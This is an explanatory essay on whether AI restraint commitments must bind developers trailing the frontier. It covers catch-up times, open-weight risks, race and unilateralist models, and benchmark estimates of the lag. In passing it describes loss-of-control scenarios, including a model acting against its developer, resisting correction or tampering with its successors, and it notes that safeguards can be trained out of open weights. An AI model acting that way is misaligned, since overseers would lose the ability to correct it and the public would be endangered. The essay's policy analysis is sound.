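# Whether AI restraint commitments must bind developers behind the frontier

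## The question and the two main answers

An AI restraint commitment is a promise or rule to withhold, delay or limit the training, internal use or release of AI systems for safety. Companies can make one alone or together, or a government can impose one. The idea gained ground in 2026. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a plan for slowing down. People who favour restraint disagree about whom it has to bind. Some would bind only the few companies with the most capable models. Others think restraint achieves little unless it also binds the developers some months behind those companies.

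Suppose a leading company finishes a model in March that could guide a novice through an attack on a national power grid. The company withholds it and trains nothing stronger. A competitor is four months behind, so if it keeps its pace, it will have a model with the same capability in July. It is then unclear what the leading company achieved by stopping.

The competitor would have caught up in July anyway, so the stop did not create the four months. Until then, the stop kept the leading company's model away from attackers and kept the company from building something even more dangerous. It may also have slowed the competitor, if the competitor relied on the leading company's work. But if the competitor publishes its model in July, anyone can have the ability that the leading company held back.

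### Leaders, followers and published weights

The frontier is the highest level of AI ability that any developer has reached by a given date. A leader is a developer whose best model is at or near the frontier, and a follower is one whose best model matches what leaders had months earlier.

People often confuse two measures of how far behind a follower is. The lag is how long after a leader the follower reaches the same level. The capability gap is the difference in their measured ability on a single date. If progress at the frontier speeds up, a follower can stay exactly four months behind while the capability gap widens, because leaders now gain more ability in four months. Once leaders stop, the important measure is the catch-up time, which is how long the follower takes to reach the level at which they stopped. Catch-up time equals the lag only if the follower keeps its pace.

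Much of the worry about developers behind the frontier concerns what they do with their models' weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can watch for abuse, cut off an account or fix a fault for everyone at once. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Such a model is not necessarily "open source" in the usual sense. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

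No developer can recall weights after publishing them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but people who have already downloaded the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. Safeguards are also much easier to remove from an open-weight model, because anyone who holds the weights can train it on harmful examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model, and that developers can seldom enforce licence terms forbidding misuse. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a partial remedy. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

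Many followers publish their weights, but "follower" does not mean "open-weight developer". OpenAI, a leader, published two open-weight models in August 2025, and some followers are closed or could be. In a July 2026 statement from Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security ministry. A rule about publishing weights would not cover that model.

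### What a commitment restrains, and against which risk

A developer can restrain three activities. It can hold back release, keeping a finished model from the public while perhaps running many copies internally. It can hold back training, so that the stronger model never exists. Or it can limit automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include "speed limits" on this third activity.

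The risks differ as well. Misuse means people use a model for harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Loss of control means a model acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. Runaway automated AI research means AI systems improve their successors faster than anyone can understand or check the results.

A stop by leaders alone does a different job for each pairing of activity and risk:

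| Risk | Leaders withhold release | Leaders stop training stronger models | Leaders stop using AI in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Keeps the ability from the public until a follower releases a model at the same level | Also prevents theft of a stronger model, but leaves leaders without that model for building defences | Delays later dangerous abilities; does nothing about existing models |
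| Loss of control | Limits the model's reach, though it may still run inside the company | Prevents the stronger model at the leaders; a follower may build it later | Keeps a model away from work in which it could tamper with its successors |
| Runaway automated AI research | Leaves the leaders' own research running, but denies followers a tool for theirs | Limits how capable the AI researchers become, though they may still find better methods | Halts the process at the leaders until followers' models can do the same work |

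Misuse is the risk that leading developers are least able to contain by themselves, because an attacker needs only a good enough model. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A government can track how fast AI is advancing by watching the largest and most expensive systems, but keeping novices from engineering smallpox requires restricting a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner explicitly leaves loss of control out of this argument.

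With loss of control, the order of arrival matters more. The first developer to build a model it cannot control may cause the catastrophe, whatever happens at the companies behind it. A follower could still cause it later, unless the leaders have by then learned to control such models and the follower adopts their methods. A leader that starts runaway automated AI research may get so far ahead that followers hardly matter. But if the leaders have all stopped, a follower that starts such research could overtake them and keep going, and a four-month lag would not have protected anyone for long.

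### The case for binding only the leaders

The leaders-only answer is strongest as a chain of four premises:

1. Dangerous abilities appear first in the models of the few developers that spend most on training.
2. The gravest harms, loss of control and runaway automated AI research, can begin inside those companies before any follower has a comparable model.
3. Followers get much of their progress from leaders, and so slow down when leaders do.
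4. The time before followers arrive is long enough to make the dangerous ability safe, or to prepare society for it.

If all four hold, binding the leaders suffices, and negotiators have only a handful of companies to deal with.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that leading developers encounter dangerous abilities first. In their model, a developer that invests *i* dollars in computing power at time *t* gets a model of performance *p* = *f*ₜ(*i*). Better chips and algorithms raise *f*ₜ over time, so the same money buys more performance each year. All developers benefit, but the one that invests most stays ahead and discovers new abilities first, including dangerous ones. They conclude that overseeing the biggest investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". They also note that some specialised models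 are an exception because they need little computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

Some evidence that the danger lies at the frontier comes from inside the leading companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making a model's aims match its developer's) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He was describing safety research at the frontier, so his statement doesn't settle whether a follower would be in a better position on reaching the same level.

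The boldest step in the argument is the claim that followers depend on leaders. Followers can read what leaders publish, hire their staff, or train on the outputs of their models, a practice called distillation. Lawfare argues that because knowledge leaks in these ways, a leader who accelerates often speeds up competitors too. If so, a leader who stops may slow them down. In *America First*, the newsletter writer mtslive takes this idea furthest, imagining a world in which US companies slow the frontier and keep their lead by coordinating only with each other. Mtslive calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of US models.

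*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) includes a plan in which a leading company spends its lead on safety work. This plan requires no agreement with the followers, but the lead must be long enough for the work.

### The case for binding followers too

Those who would bind followers as well start from the falling price of a fixed level of ability:

1. Reaching any given level costs less each year, so more and more developers can reach it.
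2. A stop by leaders does not end this, because chips keep improving and followers do research of their own.
3. The danger of a model depends on its abilities and safeguards, whatever the rank of its developer.
4. Some follower will release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, or publish its weights, which nobody can undo.
5. Leaders who expect this will not hold back for long.

Restraint by the leading developers alone therefore delays the danger only until the others catch up, or perhaps for less time if the leaders lose patience.

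The model of Pilz and colleagues also supports this chain. In it, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls as *f*ₜ rises. Training a program to label a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If leaders reach a point where extra performance brings them no benefit, smaller developers narrow the gap, because their costs keep falling while the leaders stop advancing. A voluntary stop would put leaders in much the same position. Pilz and colleagues warn that even if leaders recognise that a model is uncontrollable and refuse to deploy it, the ability to create such a model will spread until someone may do so. They expect a coordinated pause to work only while few developers have the dangerous ability.

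The concern about careless release has a basis today, since Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. The premise about impatient leaders rests on the incentives that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes: everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks losing. The employees behind the 2026 letter evidently felt this pressure, since they wanted a way to hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

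This is a good argument that leaders cannot keep a dangerous ability out of the world forever, but a weaker one against restraint, because a temporary stop is very valuable if defences are ready when it ends. Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", in which governments and companies can strengthen computer networks, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also urges more adaptation, arguing that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

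### Binding others when they reach a threshold

A compromise between these answers would bind the leaders now and apply the same rule to any other developer that reaches a fixed level of ability, called a capability threshold. In the case above, the competitor could work freely from March until its model approached the grid-attacking level, and would then have to stop as well. Small companies and universities would have no obligations in the meantime. The Anthropic statement proposes a similar threshold for testing, though not for stopping. It says all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety tests before release, and weaker ones should be exempt. Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would need to agree.

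The compromise postpones the difficulty of binding followers but doesn't remove it. Somebody still has to enforce the threshold against a developer that never wanted the rule, possibly in another country. As costs fall, more developers get near the threshold, and Toner thinks that policing a fixed level of ability indefinitely would become steadily more invasive and less effective. Models just below the threshold are also a problem, because if a developer publishes one and someone later finds a technique that makes it far better at hacking, no rule can bring the weights back. A threshold therefore needs a safety margin for open-weight models, and it works best when used to lengthen a delay that society is already using.

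### Four quantities that decide between the answers

The first thing to settle is where the danger would first appear. If it would appear among the leading developers, stopping them at least prevents it from starting there. If a follower's weaker safeguards make its model dangerous at a lower level of ability, or if the threat comes from a cheap specialised model, stopping the leaders may do nothing to prevent it.

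The catch-up time depends on the lag and on how the followers' pace changes when the leaders stop. Suppose a follower has trailed by a steady *L* months and, after the leaders stop, continues at a fraction *s* of its former pace. It then needs *L*/*s* months to reach the level at which they stopped. A follower four months behind takes four months at full pace and eight at half pace, and it never catches up if it cannot advance without the leaders. The delay can therefore be much longer than the lag if followers depend on the leaders, but is otherwise about the same length.

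The remaining quantity is the time needed to make the danger manageable. Binding the leaders alone is enough for a given risk only if the developers behind them take at least that long to catch up. Preparing hospitals for an engineered virus, repairing software and learning to control a new kind of model may take different amounts of time, so the same stop could be long enough for one and too short for another.

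## What formal models say about restraint by some developers but not others

### How long a stop by leaders lasts

The simplest model of restraint by leaders alone is the catch-up formula, *L*/*s*: the lag in months divided by the share of its pace that the follower keeps. The figures below are only an illustration:

| Share of its pace the follower keeps | Catch-up time if it trails by 4 months | Catch-up time if it trails by 8 months |
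|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 0.25 | 16 months | 32 months |

If making the danger manageable takes a year, only three of the six cases allow enough time. A follower four months behind would have to slow to less than a third of its former pace, and a follower eight months behind to less than two thirds.

The formula treats *s* as fixed, though it could change during the stop. A follower might start by applying methods the leaders had already published, then slow down when it ran out of them. If it covered half of a four-month lag at full pace and the rest at a quarter of that pace, catching up would take ten months. *s* could also exceed 1. If investors and researchers left the leaders for a follower, its pace might double, and a four-month lag would last only two months. If there are several followers, the leaders stay ahead only until the first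 one catches up.

When frontier progress speeds up, the same lag in time produces a larger capability gap. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every eight months, a leader four months ahead can complete tasks about 1.4 times as long as its follower can. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same lead lets it complete tasks four times as long.

A follower that matches the faster pace still arrives in four months. But if the leaders' work was driving the acceleration, and the follower goes back to doubling every eight months when they stop, it needs 16 months. A wide capability gap therefore doesn't reliably indicate how long the delay will be unless one also knows how fast the follower can progress without the leaders.

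### When the least careful developer decides the outcome

However long followers take to catch up with the leading developers, the delay ends when the first one does. How much that matters depends on the kind of protection society is trying to provide. Economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) discusses global public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who didn't help supply them. For some of these goods, one party's best effort is enough. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, published by Resources, gives the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years, which one country would have good reason to deflect even if nobody else helped.

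Other goods depend on the weakest participant. Eradicating polio requires success in every country, since the virus can spread again from any country that still has it. Limiting climate change depends on total effort, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from.

Applying these categories to AI takes some judgement. Misuse is mostly a weakest-link problem. Once several developers can build a model that helps with attacks, attackers will choose the model with the poorest safeguards, so the other developers' caution gives little protection. Loss of control is similar, since one uncontrollable system could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

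Runaway automated AI research looks more like climate change as long as progress depends on discoveries across the whole field, because restraint by the leaders removes a large share of those discoveries. But if one developer becomes able to sustain the process alone, runaway research also becomes a weakest-link problem.

Even when the danger depends on the developer with the weakest safeguards, a single developer can often produce the remedy. A developer that works out how to control a powerful model, or finds the flaws in widely used software, can share the solution with everyone. Leaders could do that work without agreement from followers, though followers would still have to adopt the results. Leaders therefore have a reason to give away their safety methods and help others apply them, much as rich countries pay for vaccination in poor ones.

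Weakest-link problems get worse as the number of participants grows, even if they all mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action alone. Each member acts only if they judge that the action would benefit the world, but these judgements contain random errors. If the action is harmful, one overoptimistic member is enough to cause the harm. When each of *N* members has a probability *p* of going ahead by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

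Suppose each developer able to build a dangerous model has a 5% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does is about 23% with five developers and 64% with twenty. If the first five are the leaders, a rule that binds only them removes the whole risk until followers catch up. Once 15 followers have caught up, the same rule only reduces the risk from 64% to 54%.

Those calculations also assume that all developers are equally careful. Suppose instead that four developers each have a 1% chance of publishing, and a fifth, which publishes most of its models, has a 50% chance. The chance that at least one publishes is 52%, and binding the four careful developers only lowers it to 50%. This is the simplest argument for including followers, and it depends more on who the least careful developer is than on how many developers there are.

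The formula also assumes that developers make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty safety test, they will tend to be wrong together, and adding more developers raises the risk less. A follower can also learn from leaders' decisions, and should doubt its own optimism if every leader refuses to publish a model. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a member of a group should demand stronger evidence of benefit before acting than someone who decides alone, and that the required margin rises quickly with the size of the group. Open restraint by leaders might therefore make followers more careful if they care at all about the common good, but a follower that mainly wants customers may see the refusal as an opportunity.

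The same mathematics is also a reason not to wait for everyone to agree. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse arises in reverse when any member can spoil a joint project, as when a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it. Similarly, if leading developers make their restraint conditional on universal agreement, any follower can block it. If a commitment took effect only after all 20 developers had joined, and each had an independent 5% chance of refusing, it would fail 64% of the time.

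Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, suggest that people who could act unilaterally should "comply in action, defy in thought". They concede that Galileo would have obeyed the Church under this advice, and that making cooperation easier can strengthen groups that already have too much power, such as a cartel of mafia bosses. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action, citing their admission that history gives the advice little support.

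The concern about power applies to a pact among a few rich AI companies, which could use safety as a pretext to hold back competitors. The historical objection is weaker for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights and the unilateralist's curse is worst when a mistake is permanent.

### Whom withholding delays

The unilateralist's curse concerns harmful releases, but withholding a model also keeps it from people who would use it for protection. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) asks whether adversaries or defenders have to wait longer. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies or organised criminals, might steal the model's weights, distil it through its developer's service or download a similar model from a developer behind the frontier. Defenders with little money often lack these options.

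In the model, each group finds an adequate substitute after a random wait. The chance of finding one in the next week stays the same however long the group has been looking. In the baseline case, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so the average wait is 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. After one year, an adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. The adversary finds one first about 58% of the time. Commey chose these rates to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data.

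Proposition 1 in the paper measures how much access each group gets while the developer withholds the model. Let λ be a group's rate of finding substitutes, and ρ the discount rate, which gives less weight to years further away. The group's expected access, in discounted years, is then

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

At the baseline discount rate of 0.35 a year, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, an advantage of only about 10%. Discounted access rises with λ, the rate of finding substitutes, so withholding gives adversaries an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

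That does not mean the developer should publish. Opportunistic attackers have little skill or money and may have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so publication would improve their chances far more. In the baseline case, immediate publication raises the chance of having the ability one year later by 39 percentage points for sophisticated adversaries and 50 for defenders. For opportunists, the increase could be close to 100 points.

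Commey next derives a threshold at which publishing the weights becomes better than keeping the model behind a controlled service. This result uses a simplified version of the model, in which harm grows in proportion to adversaries' access. Start with the net cost of publication if adversaries could never find a substitute. Divide it by the harm they would do with permanent access to the model, and call the result θ. Publication is then better if adversaries' rate of finding substitutes exceeds

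ρθ / (1 − θ).

If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, below the baseline rate of 0.95, so publication is better. If θ is 0.8, the threshold is 1.4 a year and controlled access is better. If θ is 1 or more, perhaps because opportunistic misuse would be severe, controlled access is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. Two people who agree about how fast followers are catching up can therefore still disagree about publication if they expect different amounts of harm from opportunists.

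A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. This helps only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the planned publication date. If defenders do so at a rate μ, and the window lasts τ years, the chance that they succeed in time is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is now the adversaries' rate. The baseline value of μ is 2.5 a year, so protection takes an average of just under five months. A four-month window then works about half the time and an eight-month window about 65% of the time. No window, however long, does better than 72%, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. With slow defenders and fast adversaries, Commey finds that even a full year can give only an 11% chance of success.

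Under the baseline assumptions, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years followed by publication with safeguards. It narrowly beats immediate publication with safeguards, and both clearly beat permanent controlled access. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3% and controlled access in 18.3%. When the ranges for the assumptions were widened or narrowed, the share for controlled access varied between 7.7% and 32.3%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tried and don't measure how likely each policy is to be right.

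For restraint commitments, the most useful feature of the model is that it adds together the rates of the different routes to a substitute. Suppose, for illustration, that followers' published models account for 0.50 of the adversaries' rate of 0.95, and theft and distillation account for the remaining 0.45. A rule that stopped followers from publishing would then raise the average wait from 1.05 years to 2.2. If followers accounted for only 0.05, the same rule would raise it only to 1.1 years, and better security at the leading companies would be a much better use of effort.

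Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out events that affect both groups at once. This omission is serious here because a follower that publishes its weights gives adversaries and defenders a copy on the same day. The assumption of a constant rate also fits poorly, because a follower four months behind gets closer every month, whereas an adversary in the model is no nearer to a substitute after a year of trying.

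The analysis also assumes that the rates stay the same when leaders stop, although fewer new leading models would mean less to steal or distil. Because it starts with a finished model, it covers misuse but largely omits loss of control and automated AI research. Commey cites a measured lag of four to seven months for open-weight models on cybersecurity tests but does not convert it into a rate, because obtaining a model is different from carrying out an attack or installing a defence.

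### Using the leaders' advantage for defence

Pilz and colleagues argue that leading developers can help defenders without publishing anything, by using their best models to protect others. This argument builds on their view that the biggest investors stay ahead even as abilities spread.

By the time an individual can afford to train a model with some dangerous ability, the large company that first built one has a much better model. The company could use it to find and fix software flaws before anyone exploits them with a weaker model. Even if more training stopped improving its models, the company could still run far more copies than a smaller developer could.

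Pilz and colleagues recognise that this defence has limits. They warn that some abilities favour attackers so strongly that a better model may not help, and that even an excellent protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The leaders' advantage is also smaller against a government than against an individual. Defenders may need permission to enter private networks or read private messages, and giving them that access creates other dangers. If a leading model is hard to control, using it for defence could be reckless.

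The main difficulty for restraint commitments is that the argument for defence by leaders depends on leaders continuing to advance. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to stay ahead partly because they keep spending more on training. If leaders stop training and a follower four months behind keeps its pace, the lead shrinks to one month after three months and disappears after four. Defence is therefore a good reason for leaders to withhold a model from release while using it privately. It is a less convincing reason to stop training, unless the existing model is good enough and the defensive work can be finished before followers catch up.

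The model also initially assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. Pilz and colleagues think that in practice leaders increasingly keep their discoveries secret, which would slow followers down and strengthen the case for binding leaders first. Another initial assumption is that developers have access only to what they can train themselves. But once an AI model's weights are published, people who could never have afforded to train it can download it. An ability can then spread suddenly, and the gradual fall in training costs becomes a poor guide to when that will happen.

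### Whether leaders stay careful when followers are close

A leader's head start also affects how much risk it takes. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster.

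The teams also have a level of "enmity", which ranges from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where they consider another team's success as bad as a disaster. When all teams know each other's capability, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the next team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 90% if the lead is 0.1 and 50% if it is 0.5. If the enmity falls to 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leading team to be completely safe.

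This model gives some support to a pact among leaders. Suppose two leaders are 0.1 apart, the nearest follower is 0.5 behind the better of them, and enmity is 1. If the leaders compete, the winner's safety level is 0.1. If they merge, their closest competitor is the follower, and the safety level rises to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge for this sort of reason. But if the leaders wait while the follower advances, their lead shrinks, and so does the safety level they would choose if the race resumed.

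The model applies better to loss of control than to misuse. In the model, the race ends with the first powerful AI and only the winner can cause a disaster, so a careless developer that finishes later does no harm. Teams also choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other afterwards.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research progresses at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm developing AI at full speed. A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle, and it ends both firms' profits. The paper examines when the firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

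In one possible outcome, called "pacing", a leader at the edge of what is safe slows to the speed of safety research. The follower continues at full speed until it catches up, then slows down too. This closely resembles a capability threshold, since the follower has no obligation until it reaches the leader's level. It shows that leaders can sometimes accept slowing down first, provided they expect followers to do the same when they catch up.

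Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical example in which the leader does not expect the follower to slow down after catching up. The leader can slow down until the follower catches up and then resume racing, or it can race from the start. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, and racing immediately is worth 0.3448. The difference is under 2%, but a purely profit-seeking leader would still race. If the follower would slow down after catching up, the same leader would prefer to wait.

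Restraint also depends on the level of danger. If the risk is low enough, neither firm holds back for long, even though both would be safer if they did. If the risk is high enough, a leader gains from at least a brief pause even when its rival never slows down. Between these extremes, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a similar result for a simpler game. Two developers each choose to be always safe or always unsafe, and an unsafe developer loses everything with some fixed probability. The only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe when that probability is below about 52%, and for both to be safe when it is above about 92%. Between these values, each developer does best by copying the other. A commitment that also binds followers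 would be most useful in this middle range, because it would assure leaders that followers will be safe too, which makes being safe the leaders' best choice.

The exact boundaries depend on invented payoffs and would move if those payoffs included harm to the public. In this version, a safe developer does not suffer from its rival's disaster, so the game understates the threat from others' carelessness. Fudenberg and Koh include harm to the rival but not to the rest of society. They note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about society's losses.

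A more important limitation is that Fudenberg and Koh tie the risk entirely to the most capable model. In their model, a follower that has not caught up adds no danger, however weak its safeguards. This simplification is reasonable if the danger comes from models too capable for anyone to control, but not if it comes from misuse, because an open-weight model some way behind the frontier may be the easiest to abuse.

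The models also disagree about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that information can make a race more dangerous. If capability and safety vary over equal ranges and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster with two teams is 50% when neither team knows either team's capability, and 67% when both teams know both. Each team in that model makes a single choice, so learning that a rival is close only encourages it to spend less effort on safety.

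Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion because the firms in their model can respond to what they see. If a firm doing safety research advances half as fast as one that races, a firm that races secretly for eight months gains a lead worth four months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The longer firms can hide their progress, the more tempting it is to cheat, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten that time. This model is the more realistic of the two on this point because AI developers can change course repeatedly. It also implies that leaders would need to see inside followers' laboratories even if the followers had not yet promised to stop, because otherwise the leaders could not tell how long they had before the followers caught up.

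## Benchmark measurements of how far followers trail

The time gained by binding only the leaders depends first on how far followers trail them. Researchers usually measure this lag by comparing the best open-weight model with the best closed ones, since outsiders can test both. The comparison only approximates the gap between leaders and followers, because some followers are closed and leaders have models that outsiders can't test. Estimates for 2026 range from two to ten months, and most of that spread comes from differences in which tests are used and how the lag is calculated.

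### Putting models on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models. It stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it, so tracking the lag for several years requires linking old benchmarks to new ones. The usual tool is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Suppose one student gets 70% on an easy exam and another gets 70% on a hard one. If enough other students sat both exams, their marks show how much harder the second exam was, and so how much better the second student did. AI researchers treat models as the students and benchmarks as the exams.

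The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses a simple version. In CAISI (2026), model *i* has a capability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

A model solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. One more unit of capability raises the chance to 73%, and a second unit raises it to 88%. Software then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

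The research group Epoch AI applies the same idea to 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. A model earns a higher score by doing well on benchmarks where other capable models do badly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scoring 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scoring 150.

### Epoch AI's three and four months

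Özcan and colleagues report that in 2024, before the index existed, Epoch AI put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI later used the index to find an average lag of three months and a capability gap of about 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

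Epoch calculates the lag for each day in the period and averages the results. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It tests significance by repeatedly resampling the benchmark results at random and refitting the whole scale. If the open-weight model beats the closed one in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up.

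This rule is lenient toward open-weight models, which can score lower in 19 of 20 trials and still count as level. A stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, raises the average lag for 2026 from four months to six.

Under the stricter rule, for example, Kimi K2.6 trailed closed models by 153 days, or about five months. The Chinese company Moonshot published the model's weights on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.60 on Epoch's index. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, released in August and October 2025, score slightly lower, at 150.00 and 150.21. The first closed model to score higher was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, at 153.45.

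The day before Kimi K2.6 was released, the best open-weight models still scored slightly below GPT-5, which was then 255 days old. Kimi K2.6 cut the lag by more than three months. The lag then grew by a day every day and had reached 191 days when Epoch's period ended on 28 May. An average of four or six months therefore summarizes a lag that grows steadily and drops suddenly when a stronger open-weight model is released.

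The capability gap may be more useful than the lag to someone planning a stop, because dividing the gap by the follower's pace gives a rough catch-up time. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A follower improving at that pace would close an 8-point gap about seven months after the leader stopped.

Open-weight models seem to have improved a little more slowly. The best open-weight score rose from 129.05 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 to 151.60 for Kimi K2.6, or about 13 points a year. The rate is only 9 points a year if measured from DeepSeek-R1, an unusually strong Chinese release of January 2025. At these rates, closing an 8-point gap would take between seven and ten months. This crude calculation assumes that followers keep their pace when leaders stop, but it suggests that the four-month figure understates how long a stop would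 last.

### Public and private tests

CAISI reached a longer estimate by testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two sets of results differ mainly because CAISI included tests that DeepSeek had not reported, two of which are not public. These are some of CAISI's scores:

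| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

On the public tests in the first three rows, DeepSeek V4 Pro is at most seven percentage points behind GPT-5.5. On the other two, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, it is more than 30 points behind. In PortBench, which CAISI built in-house, models must rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2's questions are only "semi-private" because some outsiders may have seen them.

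On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

Outsiders cannot check private tests, and CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China. As precautions, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, controlled how much computation each model could use, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty set-up.

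The weighting is more open to criticism. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, but two of them have only one benchmark each, ARC-AGI-2 for abstract reasoning and a hacking test for cybersecurity. Those two tests and PortBench make up half the total weight, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is furthest behind GPT-5.5 on these three. Three mathematics tests share only a fifth. This is defensible, since every model in the table above scores over 90% in mathematics and the tests barely distinguish between them. Still, a user who mainly wanted answers to science questions would find DeepSeek V4 Pro only a few months behind.

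The difference between public and private tests extends beyond DeepSeek and CAISI, and it also appears when each benchmark is analyzed separately instead of being placed on a common scale. This method marks every five percentage points on a benchmark and measures the time between the first closed model to cross each mark and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several marks in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them 4.3 months later. In 2026, open-weight models trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones, based on about 110 such crossings on 17 benchmarks.

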